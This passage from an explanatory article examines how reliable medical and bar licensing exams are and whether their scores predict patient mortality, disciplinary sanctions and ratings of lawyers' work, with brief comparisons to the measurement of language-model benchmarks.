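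Performance is also inconsistent within cases. *How specific is case specificity?* (Norman, Bordage and colleagues, 2006) analysed three Canadian licensing exams taken by 6,342 graduating medical students. Each exam had about 35 written cases, with questions on gathering information, diagnosis and treatment. The person-by-case variance was 0.0195, while the variance for individual questions within cases was 0.1106, more than five times as large. A student might diagnose a patient correctly and then choose the wrong drug. For a fixed amount of exam time, reliability was highest with two or three questions per case, but still only 0.579.

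Exam results can look as if medical competence were thousands of separate bits of knowledge even when a single ability underlies every answer. In *Why assessment in medical education needs a solid foundation in modern test theory*, Schauber, Hecht and Nouns note that medical assessments often leave 60 to 70 percent of the variation in marks unexplained. They then simulated exams with 300 candidates and 100 items, in which one general ability plus chance determined every answer. Differences between candidates accounted for 2.5 percent of the variance and differences between items for 25 percent. The remaining 72.5 percent was unexplained, so the results looked like case specificity.

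With those figures, the reliability formula gives 2.5 / (2.5 + 72.5/100), or about 0.78. In this simulation, a hundred items measure a candidate fairly well, even though a single item reveals almost nothing.

If one ability lies behind the answers, a high scorer will probably cope better than a low scorer with a patient unlike any on the exam. If the score is a count of separate facts, it predicts how many other facts the candidate knows, but not whether they know the one needed to treat this patient. Low correlations alone can't show which explanation is true, but the angina experiment suggests that at least some of the variation isn't due to chance.

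### How many cases an exam needs

A formula that Cortina (1993) credits to Spearman and Brown, who both published in 1910, turns the correlation between cases into the reliability of a whole exam. If performances on any two cases correlate at r, the reliability of n cases is

R = nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

This is the generalizability formula again, with r equal to σ²_p / (σ²_p + σ²_pi). Rearranging it gives the number of cases needed for a chosen reliability:

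n = R(1 − r) / (r(1 − R))

Test makers conventionally aim for a reliability of at least 0.8. The table shows the testing time needed to reach that target, and a stricter one of 0.9, across the range of correlations Norman reports, assuming 15 minutes per case.

| Correlation between cases | Cases for 0.8 | Time for 0.8 | Cases for 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 36 | 9 hours | 81 |
| 0.2 | 16 | 4 hours | 36 |
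| 0.3 | 10 | 2.5 hours | 21 |

A single case has a reliability of only 0.1 to 0.3, even if it is long and realistic and the examiner watches carefully. Medical schools have largely replaced the traditional "long case", in which a student's result depended on one patient, with written questions and circuits of short practical stations.

### Short questions against long cases

Suppose an examiner has three hours. Six realistic 30-minute cases whose scores correlate at 0.2 with one another give a reliability of 0.60. In the same time, candidates could answer 120 multiple-choice questions at 90 seconds each. Even if scores on those questions correlate at only 0.04, they give a reliability of 0.83, because there are twenty times as many questions as cases, though each is a much weaker measure than a full case.

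The same arithmetic helps explain why NCBE kept multiple-choice questions in the NextGen bar exam. If the exam's three performance tasks correlated with one another at 0.3, they would on their own have a reliability of 0.56, which is too low for a decision about someone's career.

Some formats, such as the script concordance test, fall in between. Candidates read a short case and judge how a new piece of information affects a possible diagnosis. *Script Concordance Tests*, a guide to writing them, reports that 20 cases with 60 questions take about an hour and reach a reliability (coefficient alpha) above 0.75. Cronbach introduced coefficient alpha in 1951 (Cronbach and Shavelson, 2004, *My Current Thoughts on Coefficient Alpha and Successor Procedures*). The guide advises against asking just one question per case, partly because candidates find it exhausting to keep switching between patients.

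Rencic and colleagues (2020), in *Clinical reasoning performance assessment*, describe a conflict between feasibility and validity: a reliable judgment of a doctor's reasoning takes many observations in varied settings, but watching that many real consultations is rarely practical. Short questions let examiners collect enough observations, but they resemble the job less because they leave out much of what happens in a consultation.

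A less reliable exam can predict later practice better than a more reliable one. Measurement error multiplies the correlation between the tested skill and practice by √R, where R is the exam's reliability. Suppose the skill behind the 120 short questions would correlate at 0.5 with good practice if examiners could measure it perfectly. The actual scores would correlate at 0.5 × √0.83, or about 0.46. If the skill behind the six long cases would correlate at 0.7, their scores would correlate at 0.7 × √0.60, or about 0.54, so the less reliable exam would predict practice better. If that skill's correlation were below about 0.59 instead of 0.7, the short questions would predict better. Examiners can't tell which format is better from exam scores alone, because the answer depends on how each skill relates to practice.

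### Reliability depends on who takes the exam

An exam's reliability depends on who takes it, because σ²_p is the variance between the people the examiners include. Suppose several groups take the same 200-item exam, and the error variance is 0.001 in each group, which is a standard error of about 3.2 points. If medical students' true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, σ²_p is 0.010 and the reliability is 0.010/0.011, or 0.91. In a group of stronger students whose true scores spread only half as widely, the reliability falls to 0.71. If the group also includes people who have never studied medicine, so that the standard deviation is 30 points, the reliability rises to 0.99.

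The person-by-item variance can change too, since a different group may find different questions hard. For this reason, Brennan uses "universe" for the conditions of measurement and "population" for the people measured, and notes that nobody can sensibly say which questions are admissible without some idea of who will answer them. A reliability of 0.91 estimated on medical students therefore applies to those students taking that exam. It doesn't carry over to language models taking the same exam, whether or not their scores mean the same thing.

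Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that a model's size predicts its benchmark scores so strongly that statistical estimates of "ability" can mostly reflect size. Medical students, like other human populations, have no equivalent trait. A benchmark tested on a mixture of very small and very large models can therefore look very reliable and still fail to separate the few models a buyer is choosing between. Anand measured this effect on four sets of prompts. Across a panel running from 2024 models to the newest, differences between systems made up roughly 4 to 19 percent of the variation in scores, depending on the set. Among ten current frontier models, the share was 1.9 to 4.2 percent on three of the four sets.

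There are also far fewer models than medical students. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) applied generalizability theory to five models on four benchmarks, running each model inside four kinds of supporting software. The largest source of variation, at about 59 percent, was that models did relatively well on some benchmarks and badly on others, much as doctors do from case to case. The estimated reliability was 0.25, but with only five models, the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 0 to 0.88, too wide to show whether the set of tests was useless or rather good.

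## Whether medical exam scores predict patient care

A reliable exam can still measure something that makes no difference to patients, so researchers compare doctors' exam scores with outcomes. Medicine suits this research because hospitals record which patients die and regulators record which doctors they discipline. High scorers have lower patient death rates and are disciplined less often. The difference in death rates is small, though, and critics dispute how much of it comes from the doctors themselves.

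### Deaths in Pennsylvania hospitals

The main study of the US licensing exam, *The Associations Between United States Medical Licensing Examination Performance and Outcomes of Patient Care* (Norcini et al., 2024), matched USMLE scores to 196,881 hospital stays in Pennsylvania from 2017 to 2019. It covered more than 1,750 doctors, all family physicians or general internists, according to the exam programme's announcement (USMLE, *New Study*, 2023). Their patients had a heart attack, heart failure, pneumonia, a stroke or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, which damages the lungs. When a doctor's average USMLE score was one standard deviation higher, the patient's odds of dying in hospital were about 5.5 percent lower.

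Abulela, Jurich and colleagues (2025), in *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?*, analysed the same data again. They wanted to know how much of the variation in deaths lay between doctors and how much between hospitals. They kept one stay per patient, which left 150,907 patients, 1,744 doctors and 170 hospitals. Of these patients, 4,021 died in hospital, or about 2.7 percent. The model has roughly this form:

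log odds of death = patient and doctor characteristics + b × exam score + doctor effect + hospital effect

The characteristics include the patient's age, condition and other illnesses, and the doctor's sex, country of training and number of patients. The doctor effect is whatever else makes one doctor's patients more likely to die than another's, and the hospital effect is the same for hospitals. Abulela and colleagues estimated b at about −0.06, an odds ratio of 0.94 (95 percent confidence interval 0.89 to 0.99) for each standard deviation of exam score.

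If mortality starts at 2.7 percent, the odds of death are 0.027/0.973, or 0.0277. Multiplying by the odds ratio of 0.94 gives 0.0261, which corresponds to mortality of about 2.5 percent, or one fewer death in roughly 630 admissions. The confidence interval runs from one fewer death in about 350 admissions to one in about 3,800, so the size of the effect is quite uncertain.

Bryan Carmody, a doctor who writes about medical exams, set out nine objections to the original study in The Sheriff of Sodium's *Journal Club*, including that the effect is tiny. Norcini and colleagues had compared it to the benefit of low-dose aspirin for people who already have cardiovascular disease. Carmody pointed instead to an absolute difference of about 0.2 percentage points, and to hospital stays that were less than two hours shorter per standard deviation. Both descriptions are fair, because a patient would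 gain very little by choosing a doctor based on exam scores, but if every doctor in the data had scored one standard deviation higher, and the relationship were causal, about 235 of the 4,021 deaths would not have happened.

Exam scores account for very little of the difference in patient mortality between doctors. Abulela and colleagues attribute 5 percent of the variation in mortality to differences between doctors and 12 percent to differences between hospitals. These shares come from the variances of the effects in their model, which are 0.19 for doctors, 0.48 for hospitals and 3.29 for individual patients, the last of which this type of model fixes in advance. A doctor one standard deviation worse than average therefore raises the odds of death by about 55 percent, and a hospital one standard deviation worse doubles them. A difference of one standard deviation in exam score changes the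 odds by only 6 percent. The correlation between a doctor's score and that doctor's overall effect on the odds of death is therefore about 0.13.

Some of the apparent difference between doctors may come from differences between their patients that hospital records miss. Carmody sees signs of this in the original results, where the patients of female doctors had an odds ratio of 0.82, a much larger difference than the one for exam scores. Similarly, in the reanalysis, patients of doctors who trained abroad had 17 percent lower odds of dying than patients of US graduates, a difference as large as that for three standard deviations on the exam. International graduates who obtain a US licence may well be unusually able, but they may also work in different places and see different patients. If the model did not fully separate ability from these other factors when comparing doctors by country of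 training, it may not have done so when comparing them by exam score either.

### Comparing doctors within one hospital

Hospitals differed more than doctors did, which can distort comparisons of doctors from different hospitals. Suppose high and low scorers do equally well within each hospital, but most high scorers work at a hospital where 2 percent of patients die and most low scorers work at one where 4 percent die. If we pool all the patients, the high scorers look much better because they get the credit for their hospital's nurses, equipment and management.

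The hospital term in Abulela and colleagues' model deals with only part of this problem. The model treats hospital effects as random draws unrelated to the scores of the doctors who work there, but better hospitals may hire higher scorers. A stricter method, hospital fixed effects, gives each hospital its own baseline, so the estimate depends only on comparisons between doctors in the same hospital. In the example above, this method would correctly find no difference.

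Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues (2024), in *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores*, used this method on the American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM) certification exam. They followed 6,898 hospitalists (doctors who specialise in treating hospital inpatients) who finished training between 2016 and 2018. The data covered 455,120 hospital stays by patients on Medicare, the US public insurance programme that mainly serves older people, and the median patient was 79. Gray and colleagues also adjusted for patient characteristics, the doctor's years of experience and the calendar year.

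Overall, 3.5 percent of patients died within seven days. The death rate was 8.0 percent lower for patients whose doctors scored in the top quarter on the exam than for those whose doctors scored in the bottom quarter (confidence interval 3.1 to 13.0 percent). Patients of top-quarter doctors were also 9.3 percent less likely to return to hospital within seven days, but not within 30 days.

The high scorers' patients kept their first-week advantage through day 30 but hardly added to it, while deaths from other causes accumulated in both groups. In the first week, the death rate was 3.5 percent and the relative difference in mortality was 8 percent, or about 2.8 deaths per 1,000 stays. By day 30, 8.8 percent of patients had died and the relative difference had fallen to 3.5 percent, but the absolute difference was about 3.1 deaths per 1,000 stays.

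The Medicare effect is roughly half the size of the Pennsylvania one per standard deviation of exam score, though the headline figures are closer. On a bell curve, the averages of the top and bottom quarters are about 2.5 standard deviations apart, so Medicare's 8 percent difference between those quarters works out to only about 3 percent per standard deviation. Differences between hospitals may have inflated the earlier Pennsylvania estimate. But the two studies used different exams, patients and definitions of death, and their confidence intervals overlap, so the gap could also be chance.

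Gray and colleagues' design answers several of Carmody's objections. He had complained that Norcini and colleagues left out self-identified hospitalists, although the study was about hospital outcomes. Gray and colleagues studied only hospitalists. Carmody also objected that nobody could replicate the study, because no other group has access to every doctor's USMLE scores. The reanalysis did little to address that, since it used the same data and most of its authors worked for the National Board of Medical Examiners (NBME), which helps to run the exam. Gray and colleagues' similar result is better support because it comes from a different exam, a national sample and another group of researchers.

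A later study of ABIM's own exams provides weaker evidence. Since 2022 the board has let certified doctors answer up to 30 open-book questions each quarter instead of taking an exam every ten years. *Higher Scores on the LKA Associated with Reduced Post-Hospitalization Death and Readmissions* (ABIM, 2025) reports that researchers compared the first-year scores of more than 4,000 hospitalists with the outcomes of more than 260,000 Medicare stays, allowing for differences between hospitals. Seven-day mortality was again about 8 percent lower for patients of the top-scoring quarter than for patients of the bottom quarter.

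| Study | Doctors compared | Deaths counted | Relative difference | Fewer deaths per 1,000 stays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abulela and colleagues | One standard deviation apart on USMLE | In hospital | 6% lower odds | 1.6 |
| Gray and colleagues | Top and bottom quarters, certification exam | Within 7 days | 8.0% lower rate | 2.8 |
| Gray and colleagues | Top and bottom quarters, certification exam | Within 30 days | 3.5% lower rate | 3.1 |
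| ABIM | Top and bottom quarters, quarterly questions | Within 7 days | 8% lower rate | 4.1 |

The main problem with the 2025 study is its timing. Sensible Medicine's *Marketing Disguised as Science Embarrasses Everyone Involved* points out that the patients entered hospital in the two years before their doctors started answering the questions. Scores that correlate with earlier patient outcomes can still show that an assessment identifies good doctors, but a licensing exam has to predict how doctors will perform later. The doctors had also volunteered for the new format, and the researchers excluded more doctors than they included.

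Sensible Medicine also reports that, compared with the bottom quarter, the second quarter had 3.8 fewer deaths per 1,000 stays, the third 3.9 and the top 4.1. If that pattern is real, more knowledge stops helping once a doctor is out of the bottom quarter. That would support using the exam to screen out weak candidates more than to rank strong ones. But the intervals are too wide to confirm the pattern, since each difference could plausibly be anything from less than 1 death per 1,000 to more than 7.

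### Exams against supervisors' ratings

An exam tests a doctor for a day or two, while supervisors in residency, the training after medical school, observe the doctor for years. One would expect the supervisors' judgments to be more informative than exam scores. American residency programmes record these judgments as "milestone" ratings, which cover medical knowledge, patient care, professionalism and other competencies. Gray and colleagues averaged each doctor's ratings at the end of residency and compared doctors with high averages to those with low averages.

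The ratings predicted none of the outcomes. Seven-day mortality was 2.7 percent higher among patients of highly rated doctors (confidence interval: 5.2 percent lower to 10.6 percent higher). This interval excludes the 8 percent reduction associated with high exam scores, so the study probably did not miss an association that large. ABIM's *Certification Exam Scores for New Doctors are Associated with Fewer Deaths* (2024) emphasises that even the separate rating for medical knowledge, which is meant to measure the same thing as the exam, did not predict the outcomes.

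Gray, who works for ABIM, takes the result as support for standardised exams over measures that rest on "subjective judgments of evaluators". That may be right, but the problem may only be that ratings from different residency programmes are not comparable. Every candidate in the country takes an equivalent exam, whereas each programme rates its own trainees, so a generous programme's average trainee may get the same rating as a strict programme's best one. Comparing doctors within one hospital does not remove this difference in strictness, because they may have trained in different programmes. The ratings might predict more if researchers compared doctors who had trained together.

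Some of what supervisors rate would not affect seven-day mortality. A doctor who explains things kindly and treats nurses with respect is a better doctor, but perhaps their patients are no less likely to die that week. Supervisors and examiners also agree in some studies. Wakeford, Ludka and colleagues (2018), in *Fitness to practise sanctions in UK doctors are predicted by poor performance*, mention research in which scores on the former USMLE clinical skills exam predicted supervisors' ratings of how residents took histories and examined patients.

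The finding also affects how to interpret other research on exams, which often uses supervisor ratings as the outcome measure. If ratings are a poor measure of what happens to clients or patients, a weak correlation between an exam and the ratings may be due to the ratings rather than the exam.

### One doctor among many

The objection Carmody considers most serious is that the hospital data credit each patient's outcome to a single attending doctor, when many people treat a patient who has had a heart attack. Emergency doctors see the patient first, a radiologist reads the scans, a cardiologist advises, colleagues cover the nights, and intensive care staff take over if the patient gets worse. Carmody writes that nothing else matters "if you can't reliably attribute an outcome to an individual physician."

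If the records name the wrong doctor more or less at random, some patients of low scorers are counted under high scorers, and vice versa. This makes the two groups look more alike than they are, so random errors would hide a real link between scores and patient care, not create a false one. Errors related to the scores would be a more serious problem, for instance if high scorers work alongside better specialists. Using hospital fixed effects, which compare doctors within the same hospital, reduces this problem because those doctors mostly call on the same specialists.

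High scorers may still use the team differently from low scorers in the same hospital. Gray and colleagues found that doctors in the top quarter requested 2.4 percent more specialist consultations than those in the bottom quarter, so specialists may be responsible for some of the lives saved. The hospitalist still seems to deserve some of the credit, because knowing when to call a specialist is part of the job. A more serious concern is that hospitals may send certain patients to certain doctors in ways that the adjustment for recorded patient characteristics misses. No study described here assigned patients to doctors at random.

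If doctors hardly differ on an outcome, even a perfect measure of their ability would predict only small differences in it. *Variation in Length of Stay and Outcomes among Hospitalized Patients* (Goodwin, Lin and colleagues, 2012) looked at 131,710 Medicare patients of 1,099 hospitalists in Texas. The hospitalists differed in how long they kept patients and where they sent them afterwards, but their 30-day mortality rates varied very little. A small difference is not necessarily noise, because whether chance could explain it depends on the confidence interval. Sensible Medicine calls a mortality gap of 0.4 percentage points "pure noise", but the confidence interval for that gap ran from 0.5 to 7.7 fewer deaths per 1,000, which only just excludes zero.

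Researchers can avoid some of these problems by measuring what the doctor did. *Maintenance of certification in Internal Medicine*, a review of evidence on the American board exams, describes a 2008 study by Holmboe. Patients whose doctors scored in the top quarter were 17 percent more likely to get all three recommended diabetes checks, and women were 14 percent more likely to get a referral for a mammogram. Cholesterol testing for heart patients did not differ, perhaps because cardiologists were also looking after them. The link is fairly modest even for tasks the doctor controls. Doctors with very high scores, above 600, provided all three diabetes checks only 40 percent of the time.

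Researchers have also begun to look at unnecessary care. In a July 2026 study of general internists, higher scores on ABIM's quarterly questions were associated with lower use of low-value services, according to Almanac's *Low-value Services and Longitudinal Knowledge Assessment Performance* (2026).

### Complaints and discipline

Complaints and sanctions are made against individual doctors, so they depend less on the team. Tamblyn and colleagues (2007) found that scores on Canada's national clinical skills exam correlated with later complaints to regulators. Wenghofer and colleagues (2009) found that doctors who scored higher on Canada's national qualifying exams later received better assessments of their practice from other doctors. In the United States, Cuddy and colleagues (2017) found that state medical boards were more likely to sanction graduates with lower scores on USMLE Step 1 and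 Step 2 Clinical Knowledge.

*Do Canadian Medical Licensing Exam Scores Correlate with Physicians' Future Performance* (2024) covers family doctors in Alberta and counts only complaints that the regulator did not dismiss. Earlier work there counted all complaints, including the quarter to half that the regulator dismisses. Each point lower on Part I, the written exam, predicted about 0.6 percent higher odds of a complaint. The paper multiplies this by 100 to get a 60 percent increase for a score one standard deviation (100 points) lower, but odds compound, so the increase is closer to 80 percent (1.006^100 ≈ 1.8).

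The evidence for this large effect is weak, because only 38 of the 539 doctors had such a complaint and the model used eight predictors. The researchers also used a looser significance threshold than usual, 0.1 instead of 0.05. Scores on Part II, the clinical skills exam, did not predict complaints. This seems to conflict with Tamblyn and colleagues, but a real relationship could easily go undetected in a sample with 38 cases, especially as everyone in it had passed both parts.

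A much larger British study, by Wakeford and colleagues, linked the exam results of tens of thousands of doctors to sanctions by the General Medical Council (GMC), which regulates doctors in the UK. Sanctions range from a warning to removal from the medical register. The exams were for general practitioners and hospital physicians, who take them a few years after qualifying, so the candidates were already practising. Between 1 and 1.5 percent of them had a sanction on record.

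On the general practitioners' written exam, doctors at the 2.5th percentile had about 12 times the odds of a sanction compared with doctors at the 97.5th. That ratio describes the extremes, which are four standard deviations apart. Each standard deviation increase in marks multiplied the odds by 0.54, and 1/0.54⁴ is roughly 12. The Pennsylvania odds ratio for deaths, 0.94 per standard deviation, gives only 1.3 over the same distance, so exam scores track discipline far more closely than deaths.

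The absolute risks are less dramatic, and a regulator could not use the marks to identify which doctors will be sanctioned. On the same written exam, the fitted model implies that about 4 percent of doctors at the 2.5th percentile had a sanction, against 0.4 percent at the 97.5th. If one sanctioned and one unsanctioned doctor are picked at random, the sanctioned doctor has the lower mark between 65 and 71 percent of the time, depending on the exam, compared with 50 percent by chance.

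The 12-fold figure also isn't adjusted for differences in the doctors' backgrounds. Men were more likely to receive sanctions, as were doctors who qualified abroad, who also scored lower. For the three exams for hospital physicians, Wakeford and colleagues adjusted the analysis for sex, place of qualification and time since qualifying. The odds ratios they report then work out at between four and five across the same range of marks, down from more than ten. If the regulator treats some groups more harshly, the adjusted figure is fairer, but if training abroad leaves some doctors less prepared, the adjustment removes part of what the exam is supposed to detect.

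The dates mostly rule out the possibility that the stress of a regulator's investigation caused the poor marks. Doctors typically sat the first hospital exam more than four years before their first sanction. Sanctioned general practitioners who took the written exam at least two years before their first sanction still scored about 0.75 standard deviations below average.

Wakeford and colleagues conclude that clinical exams, in which candidates see patients or actors playing them, predict sanctions better than written exams do. When they put both general practice exams into one model, sanctions differed 9.3-fold between the extremes of the score range on the clinical exam and 3.3-fold on the written one. If they are right, a format with doubtful reliability predicted practice better in this case than a long multiple-choice paper. That would count against recent decisions in North America,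 where the United States has dropped its separate clinical skills exam and Canada stopped offering its own, Part II, in 2021.

But the paper's breakdown by group makes the clinical exams' advantage look less secure. When Wakeford and colleagues compared doctors of the same sex, ethnicity and place of qualification, sanctioned general practitioners scored an average of 0.52 standard deviations below their colleagues on the written exam and 0.53 below on the clinical one. For the hospital exams, the average gaps were 0.49 and 0.48 on the written papers and 0.41 on the clinical exam. These averages are rough because some groups contained fewer than 20 sanctioned doctors, but part of the clinical exams' advantage may reflect differences between groups of candidates. Clinical examiners can see and hear the candidate, as patients can, and might respond to the same things that lead patients to complain.

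Across all five exams, the log odds of a sanction fell steadily as marks rose, without levelling off. In ABIM's quarterly questions, by contrast, everyone above the bottom quarter did about equally well. If the British pattern holds more generally, the pass mark has no natural place, because candidates just above any pass mark carry nearly the same risk as those just below it.

A multiple-choice paper on medicine predicts sanctions, which is odd because the GMC also disciplines doctors for dishonesty and crimes. Wakeford and colleagues suggest that studying medicine successfully and behaving well as a doctor draw on similar psychological processes. Conscientiousness is an obvious candidate, since a person who works steadily through a dull syllabus may also check test results and keep proper notes. The exam would then predict good practice partly because preparing for it takes diligence. This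 explanation would not apply to a language model, which did not have to be diligent to learn the material.

### Better doctors or better posts

High scorers might also do better because their scores gave them better opportunities. US residency programmes use USMLE scores to choose trainees, so a slightly higher score can win a place in a better programme, which teaches more and leads to better jobs. When these doctors' patients do well years later, the scores appear to have predicted this. Carmody calls this the Matthew effect, after the biblical line about giving more to those who already have. He suspects that the prestige of a doctor's medical school, or even the average income where the doctor was born, would predict patient outcomes just as well.

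Hospital fixed effects address only the last part of this argument, because they remove the advantage of working in a good hospital now but not the effects of earlier training. The doctors in Gray and colleagues' study took the certification exam around the end of residency, so their scores partly measured what residency had taught them. Researchers could reduce this problem by comparing high and low scorers who trained in the same programme. Since 2022, USMLE has reported Step 1 only as a pass or a fail, which stops residency programmes from selecting on exact Step 1 scores. If the exam body still keeps those scores, it could eventually check whether they predict outcomes when programmes haven't used them to select doctors.

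How much the Matthew effect matters depends on how the score is used. A patient who wants a good doctor need not care whether talent or training made the doctor good, but a regulator deciding whether to raise the pass mark should, because moving the mark changes who enters the profession without adding good residency places.

*The impact of large scale licensing examinations in highly developed countries* (Archer, Lynn and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes the claim that doctors who score higher tend to practise better from the claim that introducing a licensing exam improves care. The review covered 73 papers from a search of research published between 2005 and April 2015, and only 24 of them contained any evidence about validity. These supported the first claim, with correlations between scores and some patient outcomes and complaints. The review found no causal evidence for the second claim.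 No country had introduced a licensing exam in a way that allowed a comparison with similar doctors who did not have to take it.

Even a strong correlation between exam scores and patient care might not show that requiring the exam improves care. Nearly everyone who takes the USMLE eventually passes, as Archer and colleagues note, so the exam may keep out few people. It could still improve care by making students learn more or by changing what schools teach. After the USMLE added its clinical skills exam, over a third of the medical educators in one survey reported changes to their curriculum, but whether patients benefited is unknown. The later studies of deaths and sanctions strengthen the evidence that scores predict care. They provide almost no evidence that requiring the exam improves it, because they compare doctors who all faced the exam and, in the licensing studies, eventually passed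 it. The 2024 Alberta paper still describes the correlation with patient outcomes as modest and the research as limited.

Most of the North American evidence also comes from the organisations that sell the exams. Norcini and colleagues paid for their study out of candidates' exam fees, according to Carmody. Alex Mechaber, the vice president who praised the study in USMLE's announcement, co-wrote both it and the later reanalysis. Three of the 2025 study's four authors worked for ABIM, and the Canadian exam body analysed the Alberta data.

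Carmody's concern is that researchers make many defensible choices about which patients to include and what to adjust for, and may favour those that give the answer they hope for. This doesn't require misconduct, and he doesn't allege any. He cites an experiment in which 29 teams analysed the same data on whether football referees give more red cards to darker-skinned players. Their odds ratios ranged from 0.89 to 2.93. The Pennsylvania result is vulnerable to such variation because the upper end of its confidence interval is 0.99, and a slightly different model might push it past 1. Gray and colleagues' result is further from that threshold. Outsiders cannot easily test either result, because the exam bodies hold the scores.

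## Whether bar exam scores predict how lawyers perform

Law has no outcome measure as clear as a patient's death. A good lawyer can lose a hopeless case, and nobody may notice a badly drafted will for thirty years. Researchers have mostly relied on ratings from people who have seen the lawyer work and on records of professional discipline. Lawyers with higher bar scores tend to do somewhat better on both, though researchers disagree about how much better and why. Some US states have also let people practise law without passing a bar exam, which provides a kind of evidence that medicine lacks.

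### Ratings of new lawyers in Nevada

In *Putting the Bar to the Test*, Scott, Goggin and colleagues (2024) report what they describe as the first study to compare bar scores with ratings of new lawyers' work. They wrote to 1,414 lawyers who had taken the Nevada bar exam between 2014 and February 2020 and joined the state's bar. Of these, 524 took part. Each named two supervisors, two peers and a judge who could assess them, and most also rated themselves.

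The raters used a scale developed by Marjorie Shultz and Sheldon Zedeck, whose list of 26 lawyering skills NCBE largely included in its own survey. Shultz and Zedeck identified the skills by interviewing staff, students and alumni of Berkeley's law school. They then collected hundreds of examples of lawyers' behaviour and asked 9,555 alumni to judge how good each one was. A rater who gives a lawyer 4 out of 5 for a skill can therefore check that score against descriptions of performance at that level. Shultz and Zedeck later tested the scale on 1,148 alumni.

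Scott and colleagues used each lawyer's first-attempt exam scores, so the data include 84 people who failed at first and passed later. They adjusted for age, gender, race and time since the exam. The table shows how much higher the ratings were for lawyers who passed on their first attempt, and how much higher they were for each additional standard deviation of score.

| Exam result | Self | Peers | Supervisors | Judges |
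|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed at first attempt | 1% | 1% | 5% | 6% |
| Total score | 1% | 0% | 2% | 4% |
| Multiple-choice score | 2% | 0% | 2% | 3% |
| Essay score | 1% | 0% | 0% | 3% |
| Performance-task score | 0% | 0% | 0% | 3% |

By itself, neither the total score nor passing on the first attempt explained more than 12 percent of the variation in any group's ratings. Scott and colleagues conclude that the exam "does not meaningfully predict" whether someone will show the skills of an effective lawyer.

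The Nevada Supreme Court drew on the study when it overhauled the state's licensing system, according to UC Law SF, the San Francisco law school where two of the study's authors work. Washington State Bar News' *Admission by Portfolio Evaluation* (2026) cites the study in support of licensing lawyers without a bar exam, and states that multiple studies found bar performance does not predict who will be an effective or ethical lawyer. Newer research has not settled whether bar scores predict lawyers' performance. *Breaking Down Bar Passage* (2025), a study of the Ohio exam, examines only what predicts the scores themselves.

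### How small the Nevada effect is

The percentages in the table make the effect look smaller than it may be. Scott and colleagues divided each difference by five, the top of the scale, so 4 percent means 0.2 points. But nearly all the ratings fell between 3 and 5. The standard deviation of the lawyers' self-ratings was 0.44 points, and if judges' ratings varied as little, 0.2 points would be almost half a standard deviation.

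The share of variation explained is easier to interpret because it is the square of the correlation. A share of 0.12 means a correlation of about 0.35. At that level, if we pick two lawyers at random, the one with the higher bar score will also have the higher rating about 61 percent of the time. That is far too inaccurate for judging an individual, but it isn't negligible. In a study of Pennsylvania doctors, the correlation between a doctor's exam score and the doctor's effect on patient deaths was only about 0.13, and the exam's sponsors presented the study as support for the exam.

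However, 0.35 is the highest of the noisy estimates from several comparisons, so it is likely to be too high. An extra standard deviation of bar score was associated with self-ratings about 0.05 points (0.11 standard deviations) higher and with no difference in peer ratings.

Ratings of the lawyers who initially failed the exam also suggest a weaker relationship. Scott and colleagues report that about half of these lawyers received average or better ratings from each type of rater. If scores and ratings followed bell curves and correlated at 0.35, only about 29 percent of lawyers with scores that low would receive such ratings. This estimate is rough because well over half of all lawyers can be above average when ratings bunch near the top of a scale. Even so, the reported ratings are hard to reconcile with a correlation of 0.35 for every type of rater.

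The performance tasks explained at most 3 percent of the variation in ratings, compared with 10 percent for the multiple-choice questions, even though the tasks look most like legal work. Case specificity may be part of the reason, since candidates did only two performance tasks, a very small sample of what someone can do. Scott and colleagues suggest that the tasks or the grading may not have suited practice in Nevada. They support a plan for the state to write its own performance test and require supervised practice, but it is unknown whether a locally written test would predict performance better.

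Only 37 percent of the lawyers responded, and those who did chose their own raters. Few people would nominate a supervisor who thought badly of them, which may be one reason almost no ratings were at the low end of the scale.

The authors' interests differed from those of the exam bodies that ran most of the North American medical studies. Some were from the Nevada Board of Bar Examiners and the State Bar of Nevada. Another, the law school dean David Faigman, had written in the *Los Angeles Times* in 2017 that California's bar exam failed too many graduates.

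### Correcting for missing people and unreliable ratings

People who never became lawyers have no legal work to rate, so studies comparing bar exam scores with job performance can't include them. According to *Marooned* (2010), about one in ten American law graduates had taken a bar exam but never passed one. Their absence can make the correlation between scores and ratings look weaker than it would be among all candidates, an effect called range restriction. Without the lowest scorers, scores vary less, but temperament, workload and difficult bosses affect ratings as much as before, so scores explain a smaller share of the differences in ratings.

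A standard formula estimates the correlation among everyone:

R = rk / √(1 − r² + r²k²)

Here r is the correlation among the people studied, and k is the standard deviation of scores among all candidates divided by the standard deviation among those studied. If scores follow a bell curve and the exam permanently excludes the lowest-scoring 10 percent, k is about 1.18, and a correlation of 0.35 becomes about 0.40. If it excludes the lower half, k is about 1.66 and the correlation becomes 0.53. The Nevada study is closer to the first case, but even that correction may be slightly too large, because the study used first attempts and included some people with failing scores.

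Inconsistent ratings also weaken a correlation. Suppose two supervisors give the same lawyer a 3 and a 5. At least one of those ratings is a poor record of the lawyer's ability, and no exam could predict both. The usual correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the ratings' reliability:

corrected r = r / √(reliability of the ratings)

Scott and colleagues found only modest agreement among ratings by supervisors, peers, judges and the lawyers themselves. If the ratings had a reliability of 0.5, a figure chosen for illustration, correcting for unreliability would raise the correlation from 0.35 to 0.35/√0.5, or about 0.49, and double the share of variation explained from 12 to 24 percent. Also correcting for the exclusion of the lowest 10 percent would raise the correlation to about 0.56. For self-ratings, the correction for unreliability would raise the correlation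 from 0.11 to only about 0.16.

The exam scores get no matching correction for errors, because states use the actual scores, errors included, to decide who gets a licence.

The formula that corrects for range restriction assumes that scores and ratings follow the same straight line, with the same scatter around it, among people left out of the data. In Nevada the relationship was roughly straight over the range that the researchers could observe. But a licensing exam exists to keep out people below that range, and the formula can't provide evidence about how they would perform.

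The correction for unreliability treats disagreement between raters as random error, but some of it may reflect real differences in a lawyer's performance across tasks. A judge watches a lawyer argue in court, while a supervisor mostly reads the lawyer's drafts, and a lawyer may be better at one than the other. Treating those differences as error makes the corrected correlation too high. Bias also makes it too high if raters share the bias and it is correlated with exam results. For example, a supervisor who knows that a new lawyer failed the bar exam the first time may rate them lower because of it, which would produce a correlation even without any difference in the quality of the work.

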